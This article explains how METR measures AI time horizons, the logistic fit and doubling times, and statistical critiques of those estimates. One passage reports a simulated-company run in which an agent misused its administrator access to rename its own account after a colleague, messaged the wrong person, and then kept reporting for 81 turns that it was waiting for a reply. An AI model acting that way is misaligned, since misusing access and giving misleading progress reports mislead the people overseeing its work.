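# AI time horizons, and whether machines plan better over short or long spans

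## What is a time horizon, and what is a planning horizon?

The time horizon of an artificial intelligence (AI) system measures how long a task it can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for the same task. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. Its 80% time horizon is always shorter, because the standard is stricter. The definition comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the nonprofit testing organisation METR publishes its measurements. They show that time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019.

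A planning horizon is how far ahead someone must consider the consequences of a decision. It can be distant even when the task is short. A forester may need only an afternoon to choose which trees to plant, but the choice depends on what timber will be worth in forty years. A long task can also have a near planning horizon, as when a mathematician works for months on a proof that a colleague can check in a day. People arguing about AI often move from saying that machines can complete longer pieces of work to saying that they can plan further ahead.

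### Models, agents and training

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and it then produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it can only write, but with tools it becomes an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

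The harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. If someone asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, the harness places the request in the model's input, along with standing instructions. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the input, and the model writes its next command. This loop continues until the model marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens. Each action is called a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a harness may also keep records between steps and schedule checks.

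Wang and colleagues count the harness as part of the agent, while *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, uses "agent" to mean only the model and the method of prompting it. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so a time horizon strictly belongs to a model and a harness together.

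In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The result is a strategy, which Barak and Edelman describe in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* as a rule for choosing each action based on the history of all the earlier ones. The reward may arrive only at the end. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go this way. Such a program can sacrifice its queen, which looks like a blunder for several moves, because doing so wins the game later.

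### Five kinds of length

METR's time horizon is based on *human task time*, which is how long a task takes a person. METR hires professionals, mostly to attempt the same tasks under the same instructions as the agents, and times them. Human task time is a measure of difficulty, and it applies only to tasks whose parts depend on one another. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. Its example of a task lasting many hours is repairing a complex system in which every fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

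Chen and colleagues use "horizon" to mean the *number of steps* in a task, counted as the sequential decisions, actions or interactions between the starting state and completion. They treat this number as a property of the task and its environment, regardless of who attempts it. That is slightly too simple, because the count also depends on how much a single action can contain. METR observes, for example, that agents often write in one go code that a person would build up by trial and error.

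*Running time* is the clock time that passes while the system works. It can be far shorter than human task time, and people often confuse the two. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. Anthropic measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. Around the start of 2026, only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. At that time, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing these numbers directly. The five hours refer to how long tasks take a person, and METR's tests have no users interrupting with corrections.

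*Text in view* is the amount of text the model can take in at once, or its context window. A long task doesn't have to fill the window, because the harness can summarise or discard earlier material, though this may lose something the model will need. A large window doesn't guarantee memory. Chen and colleagues give the examples of a system that reads very long documents but remembers nothing between sessions, and one that remembers a user's preferences for months but only does small jobs. A large amount of text also doesn't make a task long in METR's sense. For example, many readers could split up a search through ten million words for one fact.

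*Delay before the result shows* is the time between a decision and when anyone can tell whether it was a good one. This is the length Barak and Edelman care about. They class the work of engineers, software developers and artists as short-term because other people can judge the product on its own merits. They class leading companies and countries as long-term because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out.

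Their bridge example shows that even delay and planning horizon can differ. A bridge has to stand for generations, so its designer must plan for the distant future. But engineers have standard ways of testing a design for stability before anyone builds it, so the designer learns within days or weeks whether the plan is sound. Most business strategies have no such test, so the delay is about as long as the planning horizon.

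### Four tasks on the five scales

The entries below are rough orders of magnitude, chosen for illustration. Nobody has measured them as a set.

| Task | Human task time | Steps | Running time | Text in view | Delay before the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A game of chess | A few hours at tournament pace | About 40 moves a side | Seconds to hours, as the clock allows | The board and a list of moves | The end of the game |
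| Repair of a software bug | An hour or two | A few dozen | Minutes | Some files and error messages | Minutes, if good tests exist |
| A year of running a small shop | Hundreds of hours, spread over the year | Thousands, most of them simple | Hours or days in a simulation, a year in life | Millions of words in all, few of them needed at once | Days for a delivery, months for a bad purchase |
| A ten-year company strategy | Weeks to write, many careers to carry out | A handful of large decisions, or countless small ones | Minutes to write, ten years to carry out | A report, or the whole record of the firm | Up to ten years |

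Planning many moves ahead is different from planning many years ahead. Chess requires more foresight per move than anything else in the table, but Barak and Edelman count winning a game as a short-term goal. A game ends within hours, the rules determine who has won, and a program can return to an earlier position and try a different move.

Fixing the bug is the sort of task that makes up most of METR's measurements. It has a clear end, and tests can show whether the repair works. The short delay in the table covers only the time until the test result. A repair can pass every test and still cause trouble a year later, when another programmer builds on it.

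Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, built a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine, to separate length from difficulty. The task is long in nearly every respect, but each step is very simple. Even so, the agents' performance often got worse as the run went on. Wang and colleagues put the length of these runs at more than 20 million tokens. They cite Vending-Bench and RE-Bench, whose tasks have time limits of up to eight hours, as examples of benchmarks that extend different kinds of length.

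*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same family, notes that a later version of the vending test covers a simulated year. It also explains that running a shop is more than a series of small errands because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. An order placed in March limits what the shopkeeper can afford in April, so the year couldn't be divided among 365 people who each took one day and all started at once.

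The scales are harder to apply to the ten-year strategy, which can mean either writing the strategy or carrying it out. These two tasks differ greatly on every scale except the last. An agent can draft a strategy in minutes, but we can't tell much from that speed about whether the company will be better off in ten years. Human task time is hard to apply to carrying out the strategy, because no single person does it. METR (2026) raises this problem in a note on the limits of its own measure. All of its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires them to collaborate, so it's unclear what a time horizon of months or years would mean.

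### The horizon a task requires and the horizon a run uses

Wang and colleagues distinguish the required horizon, the length a task calls for, from the realised horizon, the length of a particular run. They do so because a log of hundreds of actions may come from a hard task or from an easy one that went badly. For example, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

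One of their examples comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions with nothing copied. The failure came from the only two actions that changed anything outside the agent, which were renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague.

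This run was fairly long in both time and steps, but a competent assistant would have needed a few minutes. So the fact that an agent "worked for 22 minutes" is not evidence of its ability, and the same caution applies to reports of agents that run for hours or days. A better model may also finish the same work sooner, which Anthropic gives as one reason why the length of a run is an imperfect guide to how much an agent can do alone.

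Wang and colleagues conclude that no single number of steps can define a long task. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on tracking the current state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems across repeated interactions. This definition seems better than a step count for explaining why agents fail, but it doesn't produce the number needed to track progress over several years.

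### Ngo's scale

In 2023, Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested using human time to measure AI systems. Debates over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work, tended to treat it as a threshold that a system either has or hasn't crossed. Ngo proposed a continuous scale instead, on which a system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* for the task.

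A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at tasks like recognising objects in pictures or answering trivia questions. One-minute tasks include answering questions about a short passage, one-hour tasks include problem sets and much ordinary office work, and one-day tasks include negotiating a business deal or reviewing a scientific paper. A one-month AGI would have to carry out medium-term plans coherently, such as founding a startup, and a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He also extended the scale to groups, defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any *n* people working together for time *t*. He typically used "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

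This definition limits only the humans' time. Ngo deliberately set no limit on how long the machine may take or how many copies of it may run, because he expected that a system able to do a task at all could usually do it cheaply. METR's time horizon is based on the same idea but is a much less demanding standard. It measures the success rate on a particular set of tasks, mostly in software, so a system can have a one-hour time horizon on those tasks without beating most experts at most other one-hour tasks.

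One reader objected that *t* doesn't capture what the person does with the time. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a month, but the reader expected language models to manage the summary soon and the invention never, at least without new algorithms. An expert's one-second answer can likewise draw on years of study. Ngo agreed that machines would not master all one-month tasks at the same time, but he expected them to do so closer together than one would otherwise guess. He also thought machines would take longer than the reader expected to summarise a book as well as an expert.

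A startup founder may do a month of work and learn only years later whether the idea was any good. Ngo's scale counts the month of work but not the years of waiting, and METR's would do the same. A machine could therefore score much higher on either scale while its advantage in foresight stayed small, or its foresight might improve along with its other abilities.

Barak and Edelman think that superior intelligence brings a smaller advantage over years than over hours, because the distant future is hard to predict no matter how intelligent the planner is. If they are wrong, a machine that outdoes people at an afternoon's work may eventually outdo them at running a company or a country.

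## How is the time horizon of an AI system measured, and how fast has it grown?

Few tests can track AI progress over many years, because new systems soon get nearly every question right and the harder test that replaces the old one has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* compares GPT-2, from 2019, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, which could write a complex program in one go. No existing test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2's abilities and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

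Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method for measuring time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They combined several sets of tasks, timed people on them, and ranked every task by how long it took a person. They then ran each AI system on the same tasks, fitted a curve to its successes and failures, and read the time horizon off the curve.

### The tasks and the human times

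The original collection, now called Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), has 170 tasks from three sets. METR wrote 66 of them, a set named SWAA, to cover the shortest tasks. Each is a single step from a software developer's work and takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The other 104 come from HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST is a varied set that includes tasks of eight hours and more, and RE-Bench consists of research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. In one task described on emptysqua.re, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by moving its calculations to a graphics processor. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

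METR hires professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt the tasks, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, while the ordinary average would be two and a half hours. The geometric mean suits a scale based on ratios, and one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would the ordinary average.

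When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. The people it times start without background knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. Someone who already knew the code would probably finish sooner.

### The runs

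METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, for a total of roughly a thousand runs, each from a fresh start and with a limit on tokens and time. Staff check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated, and they rescore some runs by hand. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

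### The formula

METR plots success against the logarithm of human task time. On a logarithmic scale equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between one minute and two is as wide as the gap between four hours and eight. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

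- p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task.
- t is the human task time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- β (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718…
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t must double to reach h.

METR knows t for every task and whether each run succeeded, and it fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that best match those results. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, so the exponent is zero and p is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

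Calculations are easier with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. In this model, each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by the same number, e^β.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, so the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again after a failure would therefore help on only some of the tasks.

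METR uses bootstrapping to show how uncertain h is. It draws new random samples from its own tasks and runs, refits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains 95% of the resulting estimates of h.

### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The whole curve can be calculated from these two numbers.

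1. The ratio of the horizons is 289/27, or about 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings.
2. Over those 3.42 doublings the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so β = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405.
3. e^0.405 is 1.5. Each time a task gets twice as long, the odds that Opus 4.5 succeeds shrink by a third.
4. A one-hour task is shorter than 289 minutes by a factor of 4.82, or 2.27 doublings. The odds are therefore 1.5 to the power of 2.27, which is about 2.5 to 1.
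5. Odds of 2.5 to 1 correspond to a success rate of about 71%.

The same calculation for GPT-5 shows why it helps to know both horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) relayed METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These give a slope of 0.565, steeper than Opus 4.5's. The success rates below are calculated from each model's two horizons.

| Human task time | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
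|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 79% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 35% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 43% |

The 50% horizon roughly doubled from one model to the other, but the chance of success on a one-hour task rose by only about five percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement was on longer tasks. GPT-5 even does slightly better at five minutes, though a gap that small is probably noise in the fits. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the whole series.

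Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to a 99% success rate would give a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Someone who needs an agent to be right nearly every time can't tell from its 50% horizon how long a task to give it.

### The series from GPT-4 onwards

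METR released a revised suite, TH1.1, in January 2026. It added 73 tasks from HCAST and removed 15, which brought the total to 228, and it updated 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To see how much this mattered, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, three other models had almost the same horizons in both systems. METR concluded that most of the differences between TH1.0 and TH1.1 came from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

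The table gives 50% horizons, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. The intervals and the paired estimates come from METR's release of TH1.1. The horizons for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The figure for GPT-5.2 is based on Lee's remark that Opus 4.6's horizon was twice as long. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the result for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

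| Model | Released | On TH1.0 | On a later suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9), TH1.1 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 min (1.6–7.5), TH1.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | about 40 min, TH1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106), TH1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201), TH1.1 |
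| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480), TH1.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 min (81–411) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729), TH1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 h, TH1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h (5–66 h), TH1.1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Early 2026 | – | about 16 h, at the limit of TH1.1 |
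| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | about one working week, TH2, according to press reports |

The intervals are much wider above the estimate than below it. To find the top of a model's range, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Adding more long tasks in TH1.1 lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the new suite, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

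In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that an error in regularization, a technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, had inflated its results. Correcting the error cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The table's TH1.1 values for models up to Opus 4.5 date from January, before the correction.

The series leaves out some prominent models. METR has limited staff for testing, and in September 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models it had not measured.

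### Doubling times

METR fits a trend to the horizons of the models that set a record when they came out. If the trend is exponential, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a definite date, but the exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either.

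The release of TH1.1 in January 2026 came with several new doubling times:

| Models included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1.0 estimates for the models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days, about sevenfold if every 131 days, and about seventeenfold if every 89 days.

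Most of the difference between the seven-month and three-month doubling times comes from the choice of starting year. Within TH1.0 alone, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the trend starts in 2024 instead of 2019. Recent models improved faster than early ones, so a trend fitted to the whole period averages slower and faster growth. But a trend since 2024 covers less than two years, and a few unusually good or bad models can change the estimate. METR gives no confidence intervals for the doubling times since 2024.

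The change of tasks accounts for the rest. It shortens the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. Older models got shorter horizons on TH1.1 and newer ones got longer horizons, which makes the trend steeper. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released about 986 days apart, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes to 289 on TH1.0, doubling every 172 days, and from 3.5 minutes to 320 on TH1.1, doubling every 151 days. METR also measured fewer models on TH1.1 (14 instead of 33), so the two trends aren't based on exactly the same models.

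METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that this is a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule. That seems right, and it means a doubling time applies only to the set of tasks and the period used to measure it. The March 2026 correction would lengthen the January doubling times somewhat, because it lowered the newest horizons most.

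How researchers define human time can also change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues checked their trend against SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with its own time estimates, and found faster growth there. METR suggests in a footnote to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its blog post about the paper, that this is partly because the SWE-bench estimates leave out the time a programmer needs to get to know the code.

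Suppose that takes half an hour, and compare a fix that needs ten minutes of work with one that needs four hours. If the half hour counts, the tasks last 40 minutes and four and a half hours, so the longer one is about seven times as long. If it doesn't count, the longer one is 24 times as long. For an AI system that progressed from the short fix to the long one, the same improvement would appear as 2.8 doublings if the half hour counts and 4.6 if it doesn't.

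Even so, the growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR overestimated every human time by 50%, each horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

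### The update of November 2026

By the middle of 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and METR needed longer ones. On 20 November it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on evaluations of public models that bear on how far AI can speed up AI research. The update adds a second suite of tasks, TH2. The new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they did worse on these than on coding.

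The best-known numbers from the update come from the press. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in *The Information* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Faisal gives no success rate or confidence interval for either number. The working week is most likely a 50% horizon, since that is METR's main measure.

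A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's estimates of 131 and 89 days and implies roughly tenfold growth in a year. The original plot, from March 2025, showed a doubling time of seven months, but both press accounts give it as four months when they compare it with the new figure. Four months is close to the TH1.1 trend since 2023, and readers who take it as the original rate will think the pace has hardly changed.

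The reported week is consistent with the earlier measurements. If a working week is 40 hours, going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a chart with a separate estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd used Anthropic's internal index of its models' capabilities to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Both checks are weak, because the 12-hour figure could be anything from 5 to 66 hours and Todd extrapolated from an index instead of testing the models on long tasks.

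The human times are also less certain than before. Faisal reports that most of those in the new suite are estimates. Paying several professionals to spend a week each on every task would be expensive, and some of them would fail. But if tasks estimated at 40 hours actually take people 25, a reported horizon of one 40-hour week should be 25 hours.

### What a horizon of one week does not mean

The week is how long the task would take a person. Agents usually work several times faster, so GPT-6 Astra might finish a one-week task within a day.

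A one-week horizon doesn't mean you can rely on the agent for a week's work. If GPT-6 Astra's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would imply an 80% horizon of just under four hours. The slope may be steeper, which would make the 80% horizon longer. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. The same ratio would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of about ten hours.

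An agent with this horizon also cannot do half of everything a person does in a week. METR's original suites include only self-contained tasks with clear instructions, whereas much of an ordinary week is spent on meetings, questions from colleagues and jobs whose purpose changes halfway through. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

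OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that the difference can be large even within AI research. The company estimated that in October its agents completed 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, whose success rate fell with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, should succeed at about 75% of six-hour tasks like METR's. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figure covers the agents its staff were using, not GPT-6 Astra alone, and the company judged the length of its tasks in its own way.

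## How reliable are the measured horizons?

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. This wide interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the runs, not for errors in the human completion times, a fitted curve of the wrong shape, or disputes over what counts as a success.

### Who did the timed work

Most of the human times come from HCAST, a set of tasks that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin objects to how METR collected these times. METR recruited 140 engineers to attempt the tasks, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The first time horizon study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task. Witkin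 calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one network to all software engineers, let alone to everyone.

He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower work earned more. The engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and whoever was fastest also got the full rate multiplied by that average. Suppose a task takes four hours on average and the rate is $100. The fastest engineer, finishing in two hours, earns $800. One who succeeds in six hours also earns $800, while one who succeeds in four hours without being fastest earns $600. The bonuses therefore reward speed for engineers who have a chance of being fastest, but an engineer with no such chance, and nothing better to do, still gains by taking longer.

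METR aims to time skilled people, so its narrow recruitment matters less than the small number of timings. In a March 2026 research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry estimated that about 80% of individual timings fell within a factor of three of what he took to be the task's true length. By his figures, averaging three attempts narrows the factor to about 1.8. These random errors partly cancel out over 228 tasks.

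An error that affects every task in the same direction doesn't cancel out. ErnestScribbler calculated that such an error, if it were as large as the typical spread between people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short but wouldn't change the doubling time.

Measured horizons also depend on how well the people being timed know the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve problems from METR's own code as the people who maintained it. That ratio doesn't apply to every task, since many of METR's tasks involve no existing code that anyone could know in advance. If it did, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. A company estimating how much time an agent could save engineers who already know its code should still expect less than the measured horizon.

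### Attempts that failed

METR estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts. If four engineers try a task, and two finish in four hours while two give up after ten, METR records a four-hour task, though a typical engineer would evidently need longer. This makes the measured horizon too short for any model that can do such tasks. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Barry lists this correction among the reasonable changes he hadn't made.

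A related bias would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. Unlike a uniform error, this bias would change the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for it and asked METR for the data.

### Tasks that nobody was timed on

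For 29% of the tasks in the current suite, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR (2026) had estimated 26 of the 31 times. Barry found that, on tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

This noise probably inflates the newest horizons as well as making them less precise. Some tasks recorded as 20 hours long are really ten-hour tasks whose length an expert overestimated. Few are 40-hour tasks that an expert underestimated, because the suite contains hardly any tasks that long. A model that solves half of the "20-hour" tasks may therefore have a true horizon well below 20 hours. The noise makes the 80% horizon too low, because that horizon is more sensitive to hard tasks that someone recorded as short.

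Barry tried two corrections. He first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. Then he multiplied the human times by random factors, refitted the curve, and measured how much the extra noise raised the horizon. He extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without noise in the human times. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Barry has little confidence in the exact size of the correction. In his simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already had sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

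### The fitted curve

The March note also explains the error that had inflated METR's results by up to 20%. METR's program was meant to find the horizon h and slope β that best matched a model's successes and failures, but it also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. This made the fitted curves slightly flatter than the data warranted. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, which lie to the left of its horizon on the chart. A flatter curve that still passes near those results crosses the 50% line further to the right, giving a longer horizon. The effect is reversed for weak models. METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026.

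The standard logistic curve has a similar problem even without the penalty. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail trivial ones. These failures strongly affect the fit, because a failure adds about three times as much to the fitting error when the predicted chance of success was 99.9% as when it was 90%. Fitting the curve to reduce this error flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

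Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made the results strictly better, yet the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had therefore added about three hours to the published figure.

He then fitted nearly a dozen other curves, including some that allow for more careless errors and some that assume no particular formula. To compare them, he hid one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information, so the difference in slope between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may be mostly due to chance.

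The table shows how several of Barry's changes affect Opus 4.6. Figures marked "about" are either rounded by Barry or calculated from his percentage changes.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 h | just over 2 h |
| All models share one slope | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
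| Estimated noise in human times removed | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Barry defends the published results mainly by pointing out that all these 50% horizons fall within METR's interval, though they are all in its lower part. Counting failed human attempts would push the horizons back up by a comparable amount, so it's hard to tell whether 12 hours is too high overall.

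### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

All of Barry's logistic curves share an assumption: each doubling of human task time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. The simpler of their two statistical models is

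ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

- p is the probability of success and t is the human task time.
- α (alpha) is the ability of the AI system.
- β is a slope that all the systems share.
- f is a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI, also shared by all the systems.

If f is a straight line, this is the logistic curve with a shared slope that did best in Barry's comparison. METR also uses a straight line for its published horizons, but with a separate slope for each system. Nguyen and Fithian let f be a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend to fit the data, but they didn't allow it to slope downward. Their second model also gives each task its own difficulty, so one one-hour task can be harder than another.

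The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours, requires a much larger improvement.

Like Barry, Nguyen and Fithian hid groups of tasks and predicted the results. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and both of their models did better than the straight line on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the analysis barely changes the newest horizons.

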